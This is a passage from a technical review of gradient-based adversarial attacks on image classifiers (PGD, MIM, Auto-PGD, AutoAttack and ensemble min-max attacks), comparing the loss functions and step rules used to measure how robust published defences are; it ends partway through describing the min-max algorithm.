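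A second experiment compared Auto-PGD with PGD on 43 networks from published defences against l-infinity attacks. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts, so it used at most 500 gradient evaluations per picture. PGD was run with and without momentum, each at fixed step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat all six PGD settings on 32 of the 43 networks. This is a demanding test because Auto-PGD had to beat the best setting for each network, chosen after the results were known. But the count includes very small wins. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD left a robust accuracy of 55.45% and the best fixed setting left 55.47%, a difference of two pictures in 10,000.

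With cross-entropy, the fixed setting that came out best most often, momentum with steps of $\epsilon/4$, lowered average robust accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD lowered it to 54.00%. With two other losses, Auto-PGD's lead was 1.0 and 1.9 points. Replacing cross-entropy with either of those losses lowered average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD by 4.5 or 5.5 points, so the choice of loss mattered considerably more than the step rule.

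An average can hide large differences between networks. These are some of the robust accuracies with cross-entropy:

| Network | PGD, steps of $\epsilon/4$ | PGD, steps of $2\epsilon$ | PGD with momentum, steps of $\epsilon/4$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.81% | 44.56% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.88% | 91.97% | 90.29% | 89.40% |
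| Three-network ensemble trained for diversity, CIFAR-10 | 5.96% | 17.23% | 5.44% | 3.53% |
| Feature-scattering defence, CIFAR-10 | 66.79% | 57.31% | 66.50% | 62.03% |
| Adversarial interpolation defence, CIFAR-10 | 71.42% | 62.52% | 71.48% | 69.36% |

The MNIST figure of 89.40% is close to the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues reached with up to 2,000 gradient evaluations, though they may have tested a different copy of the network.

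The last three rows are a good reason not to trust any single fixed step size. The ensemble looks about three times as robust with steps of $2\epsilon$ as with steps of $\epsilon/4$, but $2\epsilon$ is the best choice against the last two defences. A researcher who chose either value in advance would have overestimated the robustness of some of these networks by around ten points.

The last two rows also show where Auto-PGD does worse than a fixed step size. Without momentum, a step of $2\epsilon$ sends every pixel to one edge of its range, so the attack tries only corners of the permitted region. Croce and Hein describe this as an informed random search. They think it does well here because these defences probably distort the loss and make the gradient unreliable, which is a form of gradient masking. Auto-PGD starts in a similar way but soon switches to small steps along a misleading gradient.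 With cross-entropy, it was at most 6.8 points behind the best fixed setting.

Even where the large step won, it left the measured robust accuracy far too high. AutoAttack, whose four attacks include two versions of Auto-PGD, cut robust accuracy on the feature-scattering defence to 36.6%. All seven attacks that used the cross-entropy loss had given figures more than 20 points higher.

Since the loss, iterations and restarts were equal, this experiment gives quite strong evidence about the combined effect of halving the step and returning to the best point. Compared with a sensible fixed step, they lower robust accuracy by about one point on average, and the attacker doesn't have to tune anything. The experiment doesn't test Auto-PGD against MIM, because its PGD with momentum used Auto-PGD's momentum term, not MIM's running sum of gradients.

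### Transformers and convolutional networks

Mahmood and colleagues did run PGD, MIM and Auto-PGD on the same undefended networks in 2021. All three attacks reduced four convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 to a robust accuracy of 0.0%, and did the same to seven ImageNet networks, three of which were transformers. Differences on CIFAR-10 appeared only among the four models with transformer layers:

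| CIFAR-10 model | PGD | MIM | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 1.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.2% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| ViT-R50 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

"B" and "L" stand for models with 12 and 24 layers, and the number at the end of the first three names is the patch size. ViT-R50 combines a transformer with a convolutional network. The order was the same on CIFAR-100, where ViT-L-16 kept 1.6% under PGD, 4.7% under MIM and 0% under Auto-PGD.

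The largest gap, on ViT-L-16, is 59 pictures in 1,000, which is too many to be due to chance. But the attacks differed in step size as well as design. PGD took 20 steps of 0.00155, which add up to exactly the budget of 0.031. If an attack starts from the clean picture, as the original MIM does, any step in the wrong direction then leaves part of the budget unused. MIM had the same step size, and so presumably also took 20 steps. It may have done worse than PGD because momentum keeps a pixel moving in the wrong direction for longer, and with such small steps the pixel can't make up the lost distance. Auto-PGD can reach the edge of the budget in one step. PGD might well have reached zero too with larger steps or more steps.

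The attacks may also have differed in their losses and amounts of computation. Auto-PGD maximised cross-entropy. PGD and MIM probably did too, since it is the usual choice, but their descriptions refer only to the classifier's loss. The settings listed for Auto-PGD include one restart but not the number of iterations. The table therefore establishes that these transformers have no white-box robustness at this budget, but it is weak evidence that Auto-PGD's step rule caused the difference in results.

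Settings may explain why a fourth attack in the same experiment, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), did poorly. BPDA replaces any layer that has no usable gradient with a smooth stand-in during the backward pass, and otherwise works much like PGD. It ran for 100 steps, five times as many as PGD, but still left ViT-L-16 with 28.7% accuracy. The settings list a learning rate of 0.5. If that was the size of each step, it was sixteen times the perturbation budget, and the attack could only jump between corners of the allowed region.

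### Spiking networks and their missing gradients

Xu and colleagues found larger gaps in their experiments on spiking neural networks, but there the attacker also has to choose a replacement for each neuron's derivative. A spiking neuron outputs 1 when its accumulated input, the membrane potential, reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise, so its true derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist.

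The remedy resembles BPDA. The forward pass stays as it is, and the backward pass uses a made-up derivative called a surrogate gradient. (The name has nothing to do with surrogate attacks, which use another model.) The arctan version, for a potential $v$ and threshold $\vartheta$, is

$$\frac{1}{1+\pi^2 (v-\vartheta)^2}$$

This equals 1 at the threshold, 0.29 half a unit away and 0.09 one unit away, so neurons close to firing get the most weight, but the others still get a little. A rectangular version gives equal weight to all neurons within a fixed distance of the threshold and none to the rest.

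Earlier work had found that several surrogate gradient functions train spiking networks about equally well, but the choice of function strongly affects attacks. Xu and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with seven of them on an undefended spiking network for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031. The attack succeeded on 94.6% of images with arctan and on 17.4% with fast sigmoid. (Their text gives the arctan figure as 64.6%, apparently a misprint, since their table shows a 91.3% success rate at a smaller budget.) Testing with fast sigmoid alone would have given a robust accuracy of 82.6%, when the true value is at most 5.4%.

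No function was best everywhere. The piecewise exponential function reached only 19.6% on that network, but it was the strongest of the seven on a spiking ResNet-18 for ImageNet. At a budget of 0.0062, it succeeded on 70.4% of pictures there, compared with 35.1% for the rectangular function.

Xu and colleagues then compared the three attacks on adversarially trained spiking networks. Each attack had 40 steps and a budget of 0.031, and PGD and MIM used a fixed step of 0.01. The defences were adversarial training with extra pictures from an image generator, "friendly" adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial examples to preserve clean accuracy, and HIRE and TIC, two methods designed for spiking networks. These are the success rates with arctan, each on 1,000 pictures that the network had classified correctly:

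| Training method and test set | PGD | MIM | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures, CIFAR-10 | 38.0% | 37.6% | 55.4% |
| Generated pictures, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.6% | 64.3% |
| Friendly, CIFAR-10 | 47.9% | 46.4% | 73.0% |
| Friendly, CIFAR-100 | 69.2% | 69.8% | 90.4% |
| HIRE, CIFAR-10 | 66.7% | 83.2% | 91.1% |
| HIRE, CIFAR-100 | 95.0% | 93.5% | 95.4% |
| TIC, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
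| TIC, CIFAR-100 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

Auto-PGD did at least as well as both other attacks in 57 of the 58 combinations of network and surrogate gradient. The exception was a HIRE network for CIFAR-100, attacked with the surrogate gradient named after the network's training method. PGD succeeded on 69.1% of pictures there, and Auto-PGD on 68.0%.

Auto-PGD was clearly the stronger attack as these researchers ran it, but it is harder to say how much of its lead comes from its step rule. The fixed step was about a third of the budget, close to the $\epsilon/4$ that did well in Croce and Hein's tests, so it wasn't an obviously bad choice. But it was coarse compared with Auto-PGD's smallest steps. Auto-PGD can shrink its step from 0.062 to about 0.0005 over 40 iterations, whereas PGD had to move every pixel by 0.01 each time and may have kept jumping over peaks, like the attack in the one-pixel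 example. Because the researchers used only one fixed step size, we can't tell how well PGD or MIM would do with a better one.

Yet the gaps of 17 and 25 points in the first and third rows are much larger than any in the controlled comparison, where Auto-PGD with cross-entropy never beat PGD at $\epsilon/4$ by more than 9.3 points on any of Croce and Hein's 43 networks. Run length may explain part of the difference, because a fixed-step attack has more chances to succeed with 100 iterations and five restarts than with 40 steps. A flexible step may also help more on spiking networks, because their gradients are only approximations.

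A difference in loss could also explain the gap. Xu and colleagues state that Auto-PGD used cross-entropy in their later experiments on pairs of models, but they describe PGD and MIM only as raising the loss of the target model. If the losses differed, they could account for much of the gap, because changing only the loss lowered robust accuracy under Auto-PGD by more than 80 points on one of Croce and Hein's networks. Rerunning the attacks with one named loss and several fixed step sizes would show how much the step rule contributes.

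The ranking also depends on the surrogate gradient. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with generated pictures, Auto-PGD with fast sigmoid succeeded 34.1% of the time, less often than PGD or MIM with arctan, so its better search did not make up for the worse gradient. The order of PGD and MIM can also change: on the HIRE network for CIFAR-10, PGD was slightly ahead when each attack used its best gradient, but MIM led by 16.5 points when both used arctan.

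## Which loss should the attack maximise?

PGD, MIM and Auto-PGD are rules for moving a picture once the attacker has a gradient. They work with any loss that has a usable gradient, so the attacker can change the loss and leave the step rule alone. By the chain rule, the input gradient of any loss computed from the logits is a weighted sum:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\nabla_x z_i$$

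The gradients $\nabla_x z_i$ depend only on the model. The loss determines their weights, which set how strongly the attack pushes each class's logit up or down.

### How cross-entropy stalls

Cross-entropy, written in terms of the logits, is $-z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating the logarithm with respect to $z_i$ gives $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_i$, and the first term contributes an extra −1 for the true class. The weights are therefore

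$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \ne y)$$

Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog, fox and wolf. The probabilities are 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, so the attack lowers the cat logit with weight 0.138 and raises the other three with weights equal to their probabilities.

All four weights shrink towards zero as the model becomes more confident. If dog is the only serious rival, its weight is roughly $e^{-\text{lead}}$, where the lead is the cat logit minus the dog logit. That is 0.00005 for a lead of 10 and 0.000000002 for a lead of 20. In exact arithmetic this would not harm an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, because shrinking a number doesn't change its sign. But 32-bit arithmetic has limited precision, so $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the lead passes about 17. The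 true class then gets a weight of zero, and the gradient no longer pushes the cat logit down. At a lead of about 103, dog's probability also rounds to zero, which is called underflow. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the underflow threshold at 16.6 for 16-bit numbers, 103.3 for 32-bit and 744.4 for 64-bit.

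Now suppose we multiply the four logits by 100. The model's prediction for every image stays the same, so its true robustness hasn't changed. But the logit for "dog" is now 200 below the logit for "cat", so the probability of "dog" is about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, and the attack doesn't move. Momentum and a different step size can't help, because they only accumulate or scale gradients that are zero.

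Croce and Hein found the same behaviour in a published CIFAR-10 network that nobody had rescaled, trained with a method called neural level sets. The gradient of cross-entropy was zero in almost every coordinate, and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant, PGD estimated the network's robustness much more accurately. In their main tests, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the network with 79.67% robust accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, although its true robust accuracy is at most about 40%.

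Zero gradients also occur in networks with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports them in classifiers trained to read marks on ballot papers. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy at a budget of 255 on the 0-to-255 scale. That budget lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero for any classifier that doesn't give every input the same answer. On one network the attack still didn't reach zero, even after extensive tuning. Running an attack at this budget is therefore an easy way to check whether it is broken.

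Another weakness of cross-entropy is that its value doesn't show whether the model is wrong. With ten classes, a model that gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and splits the rest equally is right, and its loss is 1.61. A model that gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55 is wrong, but its loss is only 0.80.

### Losses based on the gap between logits

Carlini and Wagner's margin loss uses the quantity that decides the answer, the gap between the highest wrong logit and the true one:

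$$\text{margin}(z, y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

The weights are +1 for the strongest wrong class, −1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, however confident the model is. For a target class $t$, the attacker instead maximises $z_t - \max_{i \ne t} z_i$. Carlini and Wagner also let the attacker cap this difference at a chosen value $\kappa$, so the attack gains nothing from a larger lead.

Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by another gap. With $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge \dots$ for the logits in descending order,

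$$\text{DLR}(z, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Multiplying the logits by a positive constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. The targeted version is

$$\text{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \bar z}$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean of the third- and fourth-highest logits. This version needs a different denominator because the target may be the third-ranked class. With the old denominator and a correctly classified picture, the loss would then be −1 whatever the attacker did.

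These are the values for the example:

| Loss | Logits 5, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 500, 300, 100, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.149 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Margin | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Margin, target fox | −4 | −400 |
| DLR, target fox | −0.889 | −0.889 |

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) shows that the margin loss and DLR are negative when the model is right and zero or positive when it is wrong or tied. The margin loss changes with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient. But multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change the sign of any gradient entry, so a sign-based attack would take the same steps.

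Because of its denominator, DLR also pushes down the logit of a third class. In the example, its weights are −0.125 for cat, +0.25 for dog and −0.125 for fox, so half of the downward push goes to fox, whose logit doesn't affect whether cat or dog scores higher. This effect fades as cat's lead over dog shrinks, and close to the decision boundary the gradient of DLR points in almost the same direction as that of the margin loss.

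DLR and the margin loss were the two losses that beat cross-entropy in the Auto-PGD comparison on 43 networks. DLR was slightly stronger on average, leaving 48.53% robust accuracy compared with 49.46% for the margin loss. Across all the PGD versions and networks tested, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Croce and Hein therefore recommend DLR as the more stable of the two. For networks trained against l2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

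DLR needs at least three classes. A ballot reader that distinguishes a mark from no mark has only two classes, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* drops the denominator, which leaves the margin loss. The 2026 election study makes the same change after cross-entropy failed.

### Trying one wrong class at a time

An untargeted attack tends to move towards whichever wrong class is closest at the start, which may be out of reach. Suppose the attacker controls one number $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The dog logit minus the cat logit is $-2 + 1.5\delta$, and the fox logit minus the cat logit is $-4 - 5\delta$. Starting from $\delta = 0$, maximising the margin loss increases $\delta$ to 1, where dog is still 0.5 below cat, so the model still outputs "cat". Cross-entropy takes the same path, because dog's weight in the gradient is about seven times fox's at the start. An attack that targets fox moves to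 $\delta = -1$, where fox is 1 above cat.

About 35% of random starts would lead to fox here, so a few restarts would probably be enough. In a real picture with thousands of pixel values, starting points that lead to the right class may be much rarer. This may explain the four CIFAR-10 pictures on which twenty restarts of PGD failed and the MultiTargeted attack succeeded.

Croce and Hein compared five restarts of untargeted Auto-PGD, using the DLR loss, with targeted runs against the nine wrong classes that had the highest logits on the clean image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 networks across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The gap was often one to three points, but it reached 12.5 points on one network (from 48.41% untargeted to 35.93% targeted) and was 11.7 points on the feature-scattering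 defence (from 48.96% to 37.29%).

The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack, because its nine runs of 100 iterations use up to 900 gradient evaluations per picture, while the untargeted attack's five restarts use up to 500. Still, four more restarts are unlikely to close gaps of ten points. Targeting isn't always an improvement, since the untargeted attack did better on six of nine networks on MNIST.

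### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks so that the failure of one doesn't decide the result. It first runs Auto-PGD with untargeted cross-entropy, then with targeted DLR against nine classes. The third attack is a targeted version of FAB, the 2019 attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, again with nine targets. Each of these runs has 100 iterations. The last, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake, using up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it.

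Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from recent papers without tuning it for any of them. For 49 deterministic networks, they compared the robust accuracy they measured with the published figure. Their measurement was lower for 48 of the networks, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, it was 0.03 points higher. The published figure for that network came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or up to 36,000 gradient evaluations per image.

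No single part would have been enough, as these robust accuracies show:

| Network (clean accuracy) | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (93.52%) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets (81.30%) | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| CIFAR-10 (79.28%) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
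| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues (98.53%) | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. On its own, it beat the published figure for 45 of the 49 networks and was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four. Cross-entropy beat the published figure for only 21 networks and was as much as 89 points behind the best attack. On the third network in the table, though, the gradient-free attack found many failures that all three gradient attacks missed.

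Cross-entropy did better than untargeted DLR against defences that use randomness. Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients at each step, and cross-entropy gave the lower robust accuracy in all nine evaluations. The full AutoAttack suite gave lower robust accuracy than the published figures in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

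### Is numerical error the main problem?

Yu and colleagues blame limited precision for much of cross-entropy's weakness. They build on a 2023 loss called MIFPE (Minimize the Impact of Floating-Point Errors), which divides all the logits by the gap between the highest two and then computes cross-entropy. The attacker treats the gap as a constant when taking the gradient. Logits of (5, 3, 1, 0) and (500, 300, 100, 0) both become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0), so the attack no longer stalls on a confident model.

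The new version, T-MIFPE, also multiplies the scaled logits by a factor $T$, which it recomputes at every step. A larger $T$ magnifies the logits' gradients but makes softmax more confident, which shrinks the weights. While the picture is still correctly classified, T-MIFPE sets $T$ to maximise $T(1 - p_y)$, which makes the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. For the four example logits, the best $T$ is about 1.08. MIFPE always uses $T = 1$, which gets within 0.4% of the maximum here, so T-MIFPE can improve on it very little. Once the picture is misclassified, T-MIFPE may use a much larger $T$, but by then an untargeted attack has already succeeded.

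Yu and colleagues tested the losses on 30 networks, using PGD with momentum, 100 iterations and a step size that shrank on a fixed schedule. These are four of the CIFAR-10 results, with AutoAttack figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models:

| Training method | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
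| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| Max-margin (MMA) training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

T-MIFPE beat cross-entropy on at least 29 of the 30 networks. The printed figures for the remaining one, an MNIST network, contradict each other. T-MIFPE never beat MIFPE by more than 0.2 points, and it did slightly worse on both ImageNet networks. The experiments cover only untargeted attacks, although the theory also covers targeted ones.

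The first row is clearly a numerical failure. The next two are harder to explain that way. The margin loss has no exponentials to underflow, yet it left both networks with higher accuracy than MIFPE did, and it was weaker than plain cross-entropy on 12 of the 30. Rescaling the logits also changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong class, and on ordinary adversarially trained networks this may matter more than the rounding. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help to separate the two explanations, because most of the gap should disappear if rounding is the cause.

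The last row probably reflects a different problem, which is that even an accurate gradient won't help much if it leads towards a class the attacker can't reach. T-MIFPE left the max-margin network's accuracy more than seven points above AutoAttack's result. In Croce and Hein's tests, the accuracy of another network trained by the same method dropped from 50.26% to 41.74% when targeted runs replaced untargeted ones.

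### Mixing losses

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, take the margin between probabilities instead of logits, $p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of any wrong class. Its gradient is

$$p_y \,\nabla_x(-\ln p_y) + p_{\max}\, \nabla_x \ln p_{\max}$$

which mixes untargeted cross-entropy with a pull towards the strongest wrong class. With the step rule held fixed, this loss beat cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 29 RobustBench networks tested. The lead over the best of the others was at most 0.75 points on the CIFAR-10 networks and averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet. The older losses also changed places. DLR beat cross-entropy under Auto-PGD on all ten CIFAR-10 networks, but cross-entropy beat DLR on seven of the eleven ImageNet networks.

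For their full attack, Xie and colleagues use a two-stage search from *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020). The search first raises $p_{\max}$ or lowers $p_y$ alone, then maximises the margin, $p_{\max} - p_y$. The attack came close to AutoAttack on most networks and took about 3% as long. When they added targeted Auto-PGD, the combined attack beat AutoAttack on every network by 0.02 to 0.15 points and took a quarter as long.

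However, the probability margin saturates just as cross-entropy does. When $p_y$ is close to 1, the first gradient in the formula vanishes and the second is multiplied by a factor close to zero. The 29 networks were top-ranked robust models, which are unlikely to have this problem. In Yu and colleagues' tests, GAMA-PGD, an earlier attack that also uses a margin between probabilities, left the neural-level-set network with 79.69% accuracy, no better than cross-entropy.

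Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, use two losses in turn. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for the gradient computed before Auto-PGD's main loop, then switches to untargeted DLR. Variant B reverses the order. Variant A+ adds a few early steps that push the image away from the class ranked tenth, until the tenth-ranked class stops changing between steps. This push is strange because its loss also increases with the true class's logit, so the benefit presumably comes from giving DLR a better starting point.

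These are robust accuracies on three of their twelve networks, all with an l-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and 100 steps per run:

| Test set | Cross-entropy | DLR | Variant B | Variant A | Variant A+ | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 69.55% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 68.27% | 66.21% | 67.51% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
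| Tiny-ImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 36.45% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

Variant A beat DLR on all twelve networks, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and A+ gained up to 0.4 more. A+ ended between 0.01 and 0.7 points behind the targeted attack. On the eight networks where each run had a single restart, the targeted attack took five to eight times as long. A+ is therefore a good choice when there is only enough compute for one untargeted run.

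Al-Najjar and Jelasity also suggest replacing untargeted DLR in AutoAttack with their variants, but the evidence for this is weak because the targeted attack, when it is also run, finds nearly all the same failures. On the first network, the combined result was 67.27% with DLR, 67.28% with Variant A and 67.25% with A+. On one CIFAR-100 network, the combination with plain DLR was the strongest. They tested only robust WideResNets and did not tune the choice of the tenth class. They also don't explain how Auto-PGD's record of the highest loss is handled when the loss switches. For a correctly classified picture, cross-entropy is positive and DLR is at most zero, so a record set under cross-entropy could stay above the loss at every new point until the attack succeeds.

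*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) maximises eight losses together. Its objective is a smooth version of the smallest of the eight, so the attack focuses on raising whichever loss is currently lowest. It can also spread the losses over several adversarial versions of one image. With a single version and 50 steps, it beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and five restarts on all 17 networks by 1.6 to 3.5 points, using a fifth of the gradient evaluations.

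But most of this gain seems to come from better losses, not from combining them. Earlier researchers had found four of the eight losses by automated search. One of these four was the best single loss on every network, and on 16 of the 17 networks the best single loss beat the combined attack when each had one run. Guo and colleagues picked that loss after seeing the results, which makes it look slightly stronger than it is. They also built two attacks from three losses each. On one CIFAR-10 network, the attack combining cross-entropy, margin and DLR left 68.81% robust accuracy, while the one combining three of the searched losses left 66.49%.

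Cross-entropy also causes a problem when one attack has to change many decisions at once. In semantic segmentation, the model labels every pixel, and the attacker usually adds up the cross-entropy of all the pixels. The derivative of a pixel's cross-entropy with respect to its true-class logit is $p_y - 1$, so a pixel that is already wrong, with $p_y = 0.01$, gets 99 times as much weight as one that is still right, with $p_y = 0.99$. *TsallisPGD* (2026) gives this as a reason why PGD with cross-entropy struggles to change confident pixels, and replaces cross-entropy with a bounded loss that lets the attacker choose which pixels get the most weight. Adding up the cross-entropy of several models creates the same imbalance, because the models already fooled get the most weight.

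## How can one input be made to fool several models at once?

Adding up the members' cross-entropy is only one way to combine several losses into a single number for the attacker to maximise. With $z_m$ for the logits that member $m$ of $M$ gives the altered picture, the main candidates are:

- the loss of the averaged output, $L\big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m z_m,\, y\big)$, or the same with averaged probabilities
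- the average of the losses, $\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m L(z_m, y)$
- a weighted sum of the losses, $\sum_m w_m L(z_m, y)$, with weights that are never negative and sum to one (SAGA and MORA both combine gradients with unequal weights, and differ in how they set them)
- the loss of the model that is hardest to fool, $\min_m L(z_m, y)$

With the margin loss, the last objective is positive exactly when every member is wrong, so unlike the other objectives, it directly measures whether the attack fools all of them.

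### How each objective weights the members

Suppose there are only two classes, and let $g_m$ be member $m$'s lead, the true logit minus the wrong one. By the chain rule, the gradient of every objective in the list has the form

$$-\sum_m c_m \nabla_x g_m$$

and the objective determines the multipliers $c_m$. Write $p_m$ for the probability that member $m$ gives the true class. With cross-entropy, the average of the losses has $c_m = (1-p_m)/M$. Averaging the logits first gives every member the same multiplier, $(1-\bar p)/M$, where $\bar p$ is the true class's probability under the averaged logits. Averaging the probabilities first gives $c_m = p_m(1-p_m)/\sum_k p_k$. The hardest-model objective uses $1-p_m$ for the member with the lowest loss and zero for the rest.

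For example, if one member is already badly wrong ($p = 0.01$) and the other is confidently right ($p = 0.99$), the multipliers are:

| Objective, with cross-entropy | Wrong member | Right member |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the averaged logits | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss of the averaged probabilities | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Average of the losses | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Loss of the hardest model | 0 | 0.01 |

An attacker using a weighted sum of the losses would have to give the member that is right 99 times as much weight as the one that is wrong to make the two multipliers equal. Averaging probabilities gives these two members equal but small weights. A third member with $p = 0.5$ would get about 25 times as much weight as either.

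The combined gradient depends on the size of each member's gradient $\nabla_x g_m$ as well as on its multiplier. If one member's logits are ten times as large as another's, its gradients are ten times as large too, and the combined gradient mostly follows that member. The margin loss doesn't prevent this. Using DLR for each member would remove differences that come only from the scale of the logits, but not those that arise because some models are more sensitive to small input changes than others.

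### Two models and two pixels

Suppose the attacker may change each of two pixels by at most 0.1. Model A leads by 0.15, and a change $\delta$ lowers its lead by $10\delta_1 + 2\delta_2$. Model B leads by 0.25, and the same change lowers its lead by $-\delta_1 + 3\delta_2$. Raising the second pixel lowers both leads, but raising the first lowers A's lead and raises B's.

Against a single linear model, the best change under an l-infinity budget is always at a corner of the permitted square. Here no corner works:

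| Change | A's lead | B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | −1.05 | 0.05 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | −0.65 | 0.65 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| (0.04, 0.1) | −0.45 | −0.01 |

The changes that fool both models form a small triangle at the top edge of the square, with about 1.2% of its area.

An attacker who maximises the average of the two margin losses gets the gradient (4.5, 2.5). Both entries are positive, so sign steps lead to (0.1, 0.1) and stay there. The average lead at that point is −0.5, which is enough to fool an ensemble that averages logits, but B still gives the right answer. More steps or restarts won't help, because this corner is the maximum of the average loss.

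Scaling the two gradients to the same length doesn't help either. The combined gradient still has two positive entries, because A depends mostly on the first pixel and B mostly on the second. The first entry is zero only if B's weight is exactly ten times A's. With slightly more weight on A, the attack ends at (0.1, 0.1), which doesn't fool B, and with slightly less it ends at (−0.1, 0.1), which doesn't fool A.

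The attacker can fool both models by changing how much weight each one gets during the attack. At (0.1, 0.1), only B still classifies the input correctly, so the attacker gives B all the weight. B's gradient is (−1, 3), so each step of 0.02 lowers the first pixel while the projection holds the second at 0.1. Three steps lead to (0.04, 0.1), which fools both models. The step size also matters, because with steps of 0.2 the attack would only jump between corners and would fail with any choice of weights.

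### The min-max attack

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, turned this shifting of weights into a general method. An earlier version, *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (2019), abbreviates the attack as "APGD", but it is unrelated to Auto-PGD. Written with losses that the attacker wants to raise, the problem is

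$$\max_{\delta}\; \min_{w}\; \sum_m w_m L_m(\delta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_m \Big(w_m - \frac{1}{M}\Big)^2$$

where $\delta$ stays within the budget and $w$ stays on the simplex, the set of weights that are non-negative and sum to one.

Without the second term ($\gamma = 0$), the inner minimum puts all the weight on the member with the lowest loss, which makes this equivalent to the hardest-model objective. The weight would then jump to another model whenever that model's loss became the lowest. Wang and colleagues warn that this makes the search unstable and neglects the other members. The second term, the regulariser, pulls the weights towards equality, so the objective approaches the plain average as $\gamma$ grows.

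The attack repeats three operations:

1. It keeps the weights fixed, adds up the members' gradients with those weights, takes one step that raises the weighted loss, and projects the picture back into the budget.
2. It computes every member's loss at the new picture and updates the weights to $b_m = w_m - \beta\big(L_m + \gamma(w_m - \tfrac{1}{M})\big)$, where $\beta$ is a step size. A member with a high loss loses weight.
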